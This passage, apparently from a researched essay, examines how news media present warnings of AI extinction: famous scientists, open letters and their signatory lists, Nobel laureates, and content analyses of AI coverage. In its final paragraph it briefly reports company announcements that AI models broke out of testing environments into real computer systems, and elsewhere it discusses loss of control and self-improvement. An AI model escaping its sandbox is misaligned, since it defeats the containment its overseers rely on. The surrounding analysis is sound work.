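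Merton relied mainly on testimony, and admitted that evidence about journal editors was mostly anecdote and gossip. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) provide firmer evidence from an experiment in *Nobel and novice*. They sent reviewers the same finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher, but varied which name appeared on it. When only Smith's name appeared, 23% of reviewers recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 48% when no name appeared and 65% when only Inoua's did.

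If specialists judge a paper in their own subject so differently because of the name on it, a reporter with an afternoon to write about AI is unlikely to be immune. Still, Smith was an economist being judged on a finance paper, so the experiment did not ask anyone to carry his reputation into a new field. Galanos's idea of the expanding expert requires that further step. It is plausible, but these studies do not establish it for AI. (Whether a famous name makes readers believe a warning is another matter, which experiments on persuasion address.)

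### Who supplies the quotations

Harcup and O'Neill cite research suggesting that hard-pressed journalists are more likely to use ready-made material, such as a well-prepared press release. Famous scientists and the people around them produce a good deal of this material, so they help generate the coverage themselves.

Books are an obvious source of such quotes. Hawking ended *A Brief History of Time* by saying that a complete theory of physics would let people "know the mind of God". He later wrote that he had nearly cut the line, which might have halved his sales. Fahy also recalls that *The Grand Design* gained a lot of publicity by arguing that the universe needed no creator. In both cases the claim about God attracted attention to a book about physics. In 2014, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* attributed the media's "buzzing" about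 AI to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as well as to comments by Musk and Hawking.

Appearances on *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons* helped keep Hawking's face familiar. Documentary makers presumably like a well-known face for the same reasons editors do.

An interview about one subject can easily produce news about another. Before his seventieth birthday, Hawking spoke to New Scientist about the most exciting development in physics during his career and his own biggest scientific blunder. The magazine also asked what he thought about most during the day. He replied, "Women. They are a complete mystery." CBS News, The Guardian, The Telegraph and The Huffington Post all led their stories with that answer. His warning about AI came out of a BBC interview in much the same way.

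Institutes that study existential risk also put well-known scientists forward. The Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* republished answers that Hawking had given to the public on Reddit. One questioner, who had a degree in AI, found the idea of an existential threat "very foreign" and was asking a physicist to explain it. For Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, a journalist interviewed Rees together with people from the Cambridge centre he had helped to found, including its executive director. This is not improper, since a small institute wants attention and a famous supporter is the easiest way to get it. Galanos has called for research on the networks that connect prestigious commentators with such institutes, which would help to show how much of the coverage began with reporters and how much with institutes.

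### Specialists on call

Press services can make a specialist almost as easy to quote as a celebrity. Britain's Science Media Centre collects comments from researchers when a science story breaks and passes them to journalists. It gathered ten responses when the extinction statement appeared in May 2023. Its *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* also lists the interests most contributors declared, such as one contributor's recent book on AI.

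Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, said there was "no existential threat or any evidence for one". He wanted regulation of the systems already used in policing and job interviews, many of which researchers had found inaccurate and prejudiced. Nello Cristianini, the Bath professor who had written the book, was less dismissive. He complained that the signatories had not described a single way AI could kill eight billion people, which he thought was their job.

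Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of IT at Gresham College, took the danger seriously. He asked whether a large number of superintelligent aliens with internet access might find a way to eliminate humans, and said it was prudent to treat this as a threat if nobody could prove it impossible. That standard is very easy to meet, since people can rarely prove that a disaster is impossible. When asked how the risk could be prevented, he said that nothing could be done.

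A reporter could therefore find either a flat denial or a grim warning on the same page. Specialists give better reasons, but someone still has to choose among them. Quoting specialists may not bring in many new people either. Tony Cohn of Leeds, who had told AFP in 2014 that he did not expect full AI in his lifetime, was among the ten in 2023. He still thought it was not imminent, but said the time to start planning for much more powerful systems was "certainly now".

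Reporters also tend to ask specialists for comment after a famous scientist has spoken. The Science Media Centre's ten specialists were responding to a statement that was already news. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) opens with Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within three decades, and only then gives five experts' answers, three of which were no.

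## What do open letters and Nobel Prizes add to a warning?

The May 2023 statement those ten specialists were responding to was a single sentence, which called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks on the same scale. It came with a list of signatories but no supporting argument. Hawking's 2014 warning made news because of who he was, whereas this statement did so because so many people had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

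At least one prominent letter or declaration about the dangers of AI has appeared every year since. Organisers and reporters often mention how many Nobel laureates have signed, although few of those laureates won for work on AI.

### How a joint letter works

Organisers usually draft a letter, privately ask well-known people to sign it, and then publish it with their names. The best-documented case is the March 2023 letter that asked AI laboratories to pause their largest projects. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, report that the Future of Life Institute wrote personally to leading researchers and collected hundreds of signatures weeks before publication. The letter's first readers therefore saw that hundreds of people had already signed it.

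A short statement is easier to sign because every extra claim gives somebody a reason to refuse. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, says it kept the text succinct because people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts were worried, which means that each person knows this and knows that the others know it too. A researcher who privately fears a catastrophe may keep quiet to avoid looking foolish. Once Hinton and Bengio have signed in public, the researcher knows that colleagues have also seen their names, so speaking up is less likely to look foolish. An interview with one physicist is unlikely to have that effect.

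Brevity also makes a signature hard to interpret. The sentence gives no probability, date or mechanism, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can sign it alongside someone who puts it at one in two. Both may think that even a small chance deserves attention.

The order of the names also matters. The Center for AI Safety's list is not alphabetical. It starts with Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, and Bill Gates is eighth. A reporter with room for four or five names will probably take them from the top, and so repeat the organisers' choice of who is important.

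Finally, a letter gives editors a reason to run the story today, and organisers can choose a day when reporters are already paying attention. Newser's *Nobel Laureates Demand 'Red Lines' on AI* reports that the journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, announced a call for limits on AI during the United Nations General Assembly's High-Level Week. World leaders and the reporters who cover them were in New York that week.

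### The physicists and the bomb

Scientists developed this method during the Cold War. On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a manifesto to reporters in London. Its eleven signatories were mostly physicists and included Albert Einstein, who signed shortly before his death. They warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". Hawking used similar wording about AI almost sixty years later.

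The manifesto also called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger. In 1957, 22 of them met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the Pugwash conferences have continued since. Joseph Rotblat, who had signed the manifesto, led them for many years and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation. A caption in The Nation's *Philip Webber* (2026) describes him as the only physicist whose conscience led him to leave the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

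These physicists were speaking about a weapon that came out of their own field, and Rotblat had worked on the bomb. Another signatory, the geneticist Hermann Muller, had won his Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations, so he knew about radiation's effects on living things.

But the signatories' expertise covered only part of what the manifesto said. Knowing what a hydrogen bomb does to a city doesn't help anyone judge whether governments will use one or could agree to give up war, as the manifesto asked. On those questions Einstein was a well-informed citizen, not an expert. Russell, who wrote most of the text, had won his Nobel Prize for literature.

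A physicist who signs a letter about AI usually lacks even the technical part of that authority. Hinton, by contrast, is in much the same position as the physicists of 1955, because he is warning about a technology he helped create.

### Four texts from 2023 to 2025

The main AI letters differ a good deal in what they ask for and in whether they mention extinction at all.

| Text | Organiser | Signatories | Request | Extinction |
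|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Over 50,000 within two months | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Not mentioned, but it asks whether to risk losing control of civilisation |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Several hundred | Treat the risk as a global priority | Yes, in the one sentence |
| Call for red lines, September 2025 | Three AI safety and policy groups | Over 200, including 10 Nobel laureates | An international agreement on forbidden uses and behaviour by the end of 2026 | No |
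| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Over 100,000 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Yes, as the last in a list of concerns |

Only the two statements mention extinction. The pause letter still counts as an extinction warning because of its question about losing control. The red-lines call is harder to classify. According to Newser, it warned of mass unemployment, engineered pandemics and widespread human rights abuses, any of which could do great harm without ending humanity. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed it, went further in his own comment, warning that AI might destroy "the foundations of our humanity". An opinion piece carried by ArcaMax supported the call and stressed the danger of giving AI more control over nuclear arsenals.

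Signature totals are a poor guide to expertise. Anyone could sign the pause letter or the superintelligence statement, and most of the names on a text with 100,000 signatures must belong to people who do not work on AI. Hinton and Bengio were near the top of the superintelligence statement's list, but Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon also signed. Such a list is good evidence that concern crosses political lines, but much weaker evidence about what AI will do.

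Fame also determined which signatories the public heard from. Struckman and Kupiec complain that only a few who signed the pause letter, such as Musk and Tegmark, had "entered the public consciousness". The researchers lower on the list had given the letter much of its credibility, but reporters hardly asked them what they thought.

### Counting the names

Only the extinction statement's organiser sorted signatories into categories that are easy to count. In October 2024, the first 100 names on the list were 52 "AI Scientists" and 48 "Other Notable Figures". Fifteen of the first 20 were AI Scientists, but only five of those numbered 41 to 60 were. Those 20 names also included a former prime minister of Nepal, an Apollo 9 astronaut, a former head of the US nuclear regulator and two members of the House of Lords. Someone who read only the top of the list would think that AI researchers dominated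 it.

The labels make the outside share look larger than it was. Ten of the 48 Other Notable Figures had jobs or board seats at companies that develop AI. Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Mustafa Suleyman ran Inflection AI and had earlier co-founded DeepMind. Counting all ten as AI figures would raise the AI share of the first 100 from 52 to 62, although some of them were managers, not researchers. The Other Notable Figures also include Joseph Sifakis, who won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. He won it for methods of checking that computer systems behave as intended, which is closer to AI safety than much of the work classed as AI.

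Mistakes in the other direction are rarer but easy to find. Much further down the list, a director of marketing science at Meta appears as an AI Scientist. So does Lionel Levine, an associate professor of mathematics at Cornell, though mathematicians may well do AI research that their job titles don't reflect.

Judging by their listed jobs, only about six of the first 100 names on the best-known letter, from 2023, are scientists from fields clearly outside computing and engineering, as Hawking was. They are Rees, the climate scientist Alan Robock, the infectious disease specialist Stephen Luby, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, David Haussler, who directs a genomics institute, and Ju Li, who works on nuclear science and materials. Most of the other outsiders came from politics, business, law and philosophy.

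More of them appear further down the list, in loose groups of physicists, philosophers and psychologists. Perhaps the organisers invited people field by field, or colleagues passed the statement around. The list also includes journalists from Bloomberg and Rolling Stone, and the chief news anchor of the German broadcaster DW, whose colleagues would normally report on such a statement.

### What the signatories meant

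Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, asked people why they had signed the pause letter. They emailed the first 100 signatories whose addresses they could find, along with nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. Their 143 emails led to 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. They offered online forms to people who had no time to talk. The participants read and approved how the paper represented them.

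Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several doubted that it was the right request. Struckman and Kupiec report that a large majority also did not, in one anonymous participant's words, "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole text.

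The signatories interviewed had signed mainly because they thought development was moving too fast and wanted to draw attention to it. Alan Winfield said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter made it easier for cautious companies to slow down, since a firm that does so alone may lose to its competitors. The signatories worried about harms including misinformation, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs, and the concentration of power in a few companies.

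The study was coursework, only about a quarter of the people approached took part, and the sample has too many people from MIT. People with mixed feelings may also have been keener than others to explain themselves. The study therefore cannot show what share of the 50,000 feared extinction, but it does show that a signature on the pause letter is poor evidence of that fear, because even the early signatories, whose names carried most weight, often signed for other reasons.

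At least four of the people quoted in the study, including Vardi, also signed the extinction statement. He may have become more worried in the two months between the letter and the statement. A simpler explanation is that he could reject most of a long letter and still accept one sentence about priorities. If so, the Center for AI Safety was right to keep its statement short, but the signatures are also weaker evidence of what the signers believe than they seem.

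### Hinton becomes a Nobel laureate

Hinton was listed on the extinction statement as an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Toronto. In October 2024, he and Hopfield shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries and inventions that made machine learning with neural networks possible. Hinton had extended Hopfield's network into the Boltzmann machine, which learns patterns using mathematics that physicists developed to describe large collections of particles. That connection explains why the prize was in physics, a choice that surprised many people.

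Three months later, IPPNW, an international association of doctors who campaign against nuclear weapons, advertised a webinar on nuclear weapons and AI. Its speakers included "Professor Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 Nobel Prize Winner in Physics". The description was correct but misleading in that setting, because a listener could easily suppose that a physics laureate was there for his expertise in nuclear weapons rather than in AI.

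Hinton was already giving much the same warning before he won the Nobel Prize in physics, and specialists already knew the significance of the Turing Award he had won with Bengio and LeCun in 2018. The Nobel gave him a wider audience, not more expertise, because it is famous among people who have never heard of the Turing Award. Unlike Hawking, whose fame had drawn attention to his views outside his own field, Hinton was speaking about the subject he had studied throughout his career.

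Hassabis shared the 2024 chemistry prize for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, so two of the first three people on the 2023 list are now Nobel laureates, one in physics and one in chemistry. If the organisers reissued the sentence today with the same names, a reporter could truthfully write that Nobel-winning scientists from two fields had warned of extinction, and readers would probably picture two scientists from outside AI.

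Nobel committees may influence the field more directly. A piece in Scientific American argued that their choice of which AI researchers to reward creates "a powerful incentive" for the others. The 2024 prize rewarded work on building the technology. The citation did not mention Hinton's warnings about it, but the prize gave them a larger audience.

Organisers who recruit laureates do not always claim they are experts. The Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War, held in Chicago in July 2025, described its laureates as "a stand-in for the world's collective conscience" and brought them together with specialists. According to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), two physics laureates, Brian Schmidt and David Gross, had the idea, and about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts organised the meeting.

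This division of labour is sensible, because the specialists supply the knowledge and the laureates attract attention and add moral weight. The claim about conscience is weaker, because only the peace prize rewards anything like it. The physics and medicine committees choose people for their discoveries.

### From the bomb to AI

The nuclear comparison had already returned by 2024, when The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, wrote a letter with the Future of Life Institute about "existential threats", including nuclear weapons and "ungoverned AI". Hinton signed it, but Lifeboat Foundation's *Oppenheimer's Grandson Signs Letter Saying AI Threatens "Life on Earth"* featured Charles Oppenheimer in its headline instead. Oppenheimer, who runs a project that continues his grandfather's efforts, is not a scientist with a record in AI. His surname was enough to evoke the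 nuclear comparison because his grandfather led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

In July 2026 the laureates' movement against nuclear weapons also took up AI. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that more than 200 people met at the Vatican, including laureates in peace, medicine, economics and physics, nuclear researchers, religious leaders, and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On 16 July they issued the Rome Declaration, which over a dozen laureates signed, according to *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026).

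The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) ends with a line from the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, "remember your humanity, and forget the rest." It asks for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that command and launch nuclear weapons, and says an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. It also opposes letting AI systems improve themselves without human involvement unless people can monitor and stop them. This is a practical response to the runaway improvement that I. J. Good described in 1959.

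The declaration can be read as an extinction warning about AI. It mentions "nuclear annihilation" and then "a similar danger" from AI, groups "ungoverned AI" with nuclear weapons and "other existential threats", and says that human survival is at stake. But it never directly states that AI could kill everyone or permanently escape human control. Most of the specific harms it names involve people using AI in war, cyberattacks and propaganda, or losing their jobs to it. The clearest route to mass death it describes is a nuclear war that AI makes more likely.

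The speakers at the signing had different kinds of standing. According to Independent Catholic News' *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*, Gross, a theoretical physicist, said he thought the danger from nuclear weapons was now much greater than 30 years ago, because arms control treaties had disappeared and nine countries had the bomb. The astrophysicist Daniel Holz, who helped organise both assemblies, spoke about AI as well, and Clarke quotes him as calling it "a technology we do not understand". Ressa has spent years reporting on online disinformation, and the declaration's passage about facts, truth and trust closely follows a line she often uses in her speeches. The actor Sharon Stone also spoke, as a "Peace Ambassador".

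Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, called the declaration a useful starting point. He added that its value would depend on whether governments turned its principles into rules, Clarke reports.

### Laureates on their own subject

Three days before the signing in Rome, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives published a letter about AI and the economy. Reuters' *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026) counted 15 Nobel laureates among them on the day of release, and Sunil's *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI* (2026) counted 16 a day later. The letter is four sentences long, according to Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). It predicts a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution, with risks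 such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as higher living standards.

The letter does not mention extinction. Its laureates were speaking mostly about their own subject, since economists study how new technology affects jobs and wages. But everything in the letter depends on the claim in its first sentence that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". That claim is about AI, not economics, so readers have to rely on the AI researchers who signed, including Bengio and LeCun. The two have disagreed publicly for years about whether AI threatens humanity, but they could both sign a letter about jobs without settling that disagreement.

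A signatory's standing depends heavily on the topic. The economists Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek are among the leading specialists on AI's effect on jobs. Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford laboratory that organised the letter, and Korinek, of the University of Virginia, led the initiative. Both had also signed the extinction statement in 2023, but they were outsiders on the question of whether AI could end humanity, and the Center for AI Safety listed them among the "Other Notable Figures".

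Later the same month, 1,171 employees of AI companies published a warning, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to help develop ways to slow progress if necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's chief scientist. The statement is about losing control and does not mention extinction. The signatories' authority came from working on the systems in question, so they did not need laureates from other fields. They also have a financial interest in how governments regulate those systems, though asking for help to slow down does not obviously serve that interest.

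Other campaigns no longer rely mainly on scientists. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, calls for people to stay in charge of AI. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Unlike a famous physicist, these groups can claim to speak for their members.

On 8 December 2026, The Nation published an open letter from antinuclear campaigners to engineers and researchers at the leading AI laboratories. Ira Helfand and Philip Webber wrote it with more than 40 leaders from Pugwash, IPPNW and other disarmament groups. Dmitry Muratov, a Russian newspaper editor who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, and the AI researcher Russell supported it. According to the magazine's summary, which does not mention extinction, the letter asks laboratory staff to "draw a line before their leverage disappears".

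The magazine illustrated the letter with a photograph of Rotblat in his London office in 1955. People in the laboratories who read the letter are in a position more like Rotblat's than most of the signatories are, because they work on the technology and could refuse to continue.

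## How do news reports present these warnings?

Extinction warnings make up a small part of AI news. Among English-language articles from 27 countries that mentioned some harm from AI, about one in fourteen mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Reports that carry such a warning rely on a few devices, such as a comparison with nuclear weapons or a single alarming percentage. Some reports include much more information about the speaker than others.

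The figures come from content analyses, in which researchers sort a sample of articles by fixed rules and count the results. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in their rules.

### AI news before ChatGPT

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, randomly sampled 399 articles from five American newspapers published between January 2009 and September 2018. Three graduate students recorded each article's topics, its sources and the risks and benefits it mentioned. About 35% of the articles were mainly about business and the economy. Slightly more articles mentioned a benefit (53%) than a risk (48%). The most common risks were the technology's shortcomings, lost jobs and lost privacy.

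"Threat" was the main topic of 34 articles, or about 9%. That category presumably includes extinction warnings, but it may be broader. The students also rated how specifically each article described the risks it raised. Articles were fairly specific about misuse, ethical problems and lost jobs but vaguer about threats to human existence. This would be expected if reporters were relying on remarks like Hawking's, which contained very little detail.

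In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) used a computer program to sort 3,098 articles published in The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo between January 2010 and May 2021. The program put articles that used similar words into 14 groups, and Nguyen and Hekman named each group after its most typical words. Two researchers checked 210 articles by hand and agreed with the program about 90% of the time.

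Extinction did not form its own group. Some extinction warnings probably ended up in the largest group, "Robots in Culture", which had 691 articles and typical words such as "robot", "fiction" and "story". Nguyen and Hekman also searched for four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and false information. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one, and the coverage grew more critical over the decade. Extinction was not one of the four risks, so the study cannot show how often it came up.

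In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles and costs outweighed benefits in 37%.

The most common complaint, in 53% of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used it often criticised it as hype. One exception was a Washington Post piece by Emba, who wrote that people might have produced "something we cannot govern". These papers generally treated AI as an ordinary technology that had disappointed some of its supporters.

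### AI news since ChatGPT

The same three papers published far more about AI in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the tone of AI news may have changed too. Vicsek and colleagues cite studies, including Roe and Perkins's 2023 study of British headlines, that suggest journalists were emphasising risks more than before. They also cite a preprint that found positive coverage still dominated. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) reports that Roe and Perkins did not find strong political polarisation in the headlines.

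João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined The New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian paper Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that reporters were fascinated by ChatGPT but did more than hype it. Reporters wrote as though AI's impact was unavoidable but its course was uncertain. Magalhães and Smit call this a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI, and journalists take part in the story as well as report it.

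Extinction warnings fit this kind of drama because they usually assume that the technology is coming but leave the outcome open. Magalhães objects that presenting AI as inevitable benefits the big technology companies. He thinks journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist how companies are developing and introducing it.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) did a much larger study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They used GDELT, a database of online news, to find English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 41 AI keywords. After filtering out corporate blogs and questionable outlets, they had links to 163,314 articles, of which they could download 42,853. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then picked out the articles that described a harm from AI and sorted the harms into categories. This left 16,312 articles from 27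 countries.

Societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of these articles. Legal risks, such as discrimination and invasions of privacy, appeared in 32.9%. Existential risks appeared in 7.24%, and only environmental risks, of the six categories, were less common. Existential risks appeared more often in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%), and more often in Europe and the Middle East (about 9%) than in other regions.

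These percentages are shares of the articles that mentioned a harm. Only about 1,200 articles mentioned an existential risk, which is less than 3% of all the AI articles downloaded. The 7.24% figure is also imprecise. When Allaham and his co-authors tested GPT-4o on 1,060 harms that they had sorted by hand, it scored 0.60 on a measure where 1 is perfect, so they reported only the categories in which it had found at least 70% of the cases that belonged there. Their existential category also includes loss of control that leads to war, which might not kill everyone.

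The other study by the same three researchers covers six countries and 12,385 articles. It uses the same database and the same months as the first study, so it is not independent support for it. The researchers sorted the harms with a different list of categories, which has no separate category for existential risk. GPT-4o did much better with this list, scoring 0.90.

### Why the results differ

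The studies chose their articles in different ways and had different places to put an extinction warning.

| Study | Articles included | Where an extinction warning would count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues | Any that mentioned "artificial intelligence" | "Threat" as the main topic | 34 of 399 |
| Nguyen and Hekman | AI in the title or summary, or twice in the text | No category | No figure |
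| Vicsek and colleagues | AI as a central topic | Threat to humanity's existence | "A few" of 208 |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | Any of 41 keywords, and at least one harm | "Existential risks" | 7.24% |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | Any of 40 keywords, and at least one harm | "AI system safety, failures and limitations" | 20.0% in the US |

In the last two rows, the American figure includes articles about ordinary faults, such as a chatbot with weak safeguards, as well as extinction warnings. The rows therefore don't show that American outlets published nearly three times as many extinction warnings as the world average. Left-leaning American outlets wrote mostly about these ordinary faults, while right-leaning ones concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control. The two groups could have similar totals in this category even though they covered very different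 risks.

Search terms affect the results just as much. Nerlich searched for the phrase "existential risk", so all of her articles mentioned it. Chuan and colleagues accepted any article that mentioned artificial intelligence, which brings in many business stories and makes warnings look rarer.

The choice of newspapers also affects the tone a study finds. Nearly half of the articles in *Disappointment or hype?* came from The Wall Street Journal, where benefits outweighed costs in 58% of articles, compared with 29% in The Washington Post. A sample with fewer business articles would have looked gloomier. Dead links and paywalls kept most of the articles found for the 27-country study out of its sample, so newspapers that charge their readers are probably under-represented.

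Findings of frightening headlines and sober articles can both be correct, because some researchers read only headlines and others read whole articles. Vicsek and colleagues point out that there was so much coverage after ChatGPT that most studies looked only at headlines or parts of articles. Editors write headlines to attract attention, so a study of headlines will tend to find more alarm than a study of the text below them. The British headlines also came from 2023, after ChatGPT's release, while the cautious articles in the three American dailies came from before it.

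None of these methods measures a sudden burst of coverage well. A few days of heavy coverage, such as Hawking's warning received in 2014, barely change an average over several years. A count of articles also gives equal weight to a story that millions read and one that hardly anybody opened.

### What the studies record about speakers

Chuan, Vicsek, Allaham, and Nguyen and Hekman did not record which field each quoted speaker came from, so their studies cannot show how often reporters quote physicists rather than AI researchers on human extinction.

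Chuan and colleagues came closest to identifying scientists' fields. They found people from companies in 65% of articles and scientists in 29%, and they had a separate code for celebrities. Hawking could have been coded as a scientist, a celebrity or both, but not as a physicist. Vicsek's team coded whether a source had ties to a company, so Rees, an astronomer, and Russell, an AI researcher, would both have counted as experts without such ties. Nguyen and Hekman studied the reporters and found that a few prolific ones dominated, including Cade Metz, who wrote close to 200 articles on AI for Wired and The New York Times.

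Coding speakers more carefully would be worthwhile. Vicsek and colleagues also recorded whether each source had a stake in the AI product under discussion, and they counted university researchers who were developing it as having one. Benefits dominated in 71% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, but in 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Costs dominated in 56% of the articles that quoted a former employee of a technology company, and in seven of the eight that quoted an activist.

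These figures do not prove that the sources changed the articles, because a reporter already writing a critical article has good reason to call a former employee. Still, the gap is large enough that a study of extinction warnings should record who is speaking. Researchers could check each speaker's record of work on AI, as Shepherd did for marijuana, and note whether the article gave readers any reason to think the speaker would know.

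### Films, bombs and percentages

Reports of extinction warnings often use the same devices, and the oldest is probably the reference to science-fiction films. Tabloids nicknamed the Cambridge centre "Terminator studies". TechRadar's *'That branch of AI is lethal'* describes a warning from the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson as sounding "more like a line from a disaster movie" than a science lecture. In *Neil deGrasse Tyson Says Not All A.I. Is Bad* (2026), the celebrity news site TMZ mentions a chance that "robots will kill us all". But the warning that prompted TMZ's questions was about software that could hack anything and acquire money and power.

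Film robots also tend to hate people. In a debate that Tyson hosted in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said the real problem was "indifference", according to the transcript in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026).

Comparisons with nuclear weapons are also common. Magalhães and Smit found that all three newspapers they studied compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change. Such comparisons convey how bad the outcome might be but not how it would happen, and they can alter a speaker's point. TechRadar summarized Tyson as arguing that very advanced AI "could pose risks on the scale of nuclear weapons", which is a fair reading because he did call one kind of AI lethal.

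Tyson brought up nuclear weapons mainly as a reason for hope. He said that mutual assured destruction, the Cold War prospect that any nuclear attack would bring a retaliation that killed everyone, had led governments to negotiate. He had "some confidence" that the dangers of AI would do the same. TechRadar reported the danger and the treaty he wanted but didn't mention that confidence.

Editors like a single probability because it fits in a headline. On 9 September 2026, Tom's Hardware ran the headline *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, based on an estimate for the next ten years by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Underneath, the site joked that this was "Just slightly less than the Jets' 2026 playoff odds", referring to the American football team. People can base a team's odds on many seasons of results, but there is no such record for human extinction. A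 headline makes Hubinger's number look like a measurement, when it expresses how worried he is after thinking about the evidence.

About a week later, TMZ reported that Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, also put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%, "if corporations don't act fast". TMZ then calculated that people had a 90% chance of survival, without taking Coxon's condition into account. He would presumably give a lower chance of extinction if companies did act fast.

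Nicknames and prizes quickly give a speaker authority. The headline of Ma's 2026 article on how humanity could end called Hinton the "Godfather of AI". The nickname correctly suggests that he helped to found the field, but readers can't tell from it whether he has studied the danger he is warning about. Journalists also use it for Bengio, who broadly agrees with Hinton about the risk, and for LeCun, who does not. A prize can impress people even if they have forgotten what it was for. At the museum debate, Tyson described Hinton to the audience as one of the fathers of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, in chemistry, he thought, and Soares reminded him that the prize was in physics.

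Reporters often pair a warning with a sceptic's view. In 2014, the BBC quoted Rollo Carpenter after Hawking, and his name and job gave readers some basis for judging his view. TechRadar's article on Tyson says only that "the counterargument" is that such fears are speculative and could slow useful innovation. It names nobody who holds this view, so readers cannot tell whether half the field shares it or only a handful of people.

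### Two speakers in September 2026

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that some people in AI development believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), published by Fortune.

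Readers can easily confuse Coxon with Hubinger because Tom's Hardware put both men in one headline without naming either. Coxon, who resigned, had worked on pretraining rather than safety research. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns general patterns from a vast amount of text. Hubinger works on safety and was still at Anthropic when he gave the figure of more than 10%. He also said the company was "trying its best".

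The Associated Press told readers why Coxon might be well informed, saying in its second paragraph that he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI. It left out that the research was on pretraining, though Tom's Hardware quoted the post in which he named that speciality. The detail would have helped readers judge his warning. Someone who does pretraining research can see how quickly models are improving, and Coxon could also see how two companies behaved, but the work gives a less direct view of whether people will be able to control future systems.

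Fortune's headline referred to "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", though he had split those years between two companies. The article does not describe anything specific he saw at either one. Its evidence comes from elsewhere, such as both companies' announcements that summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems.

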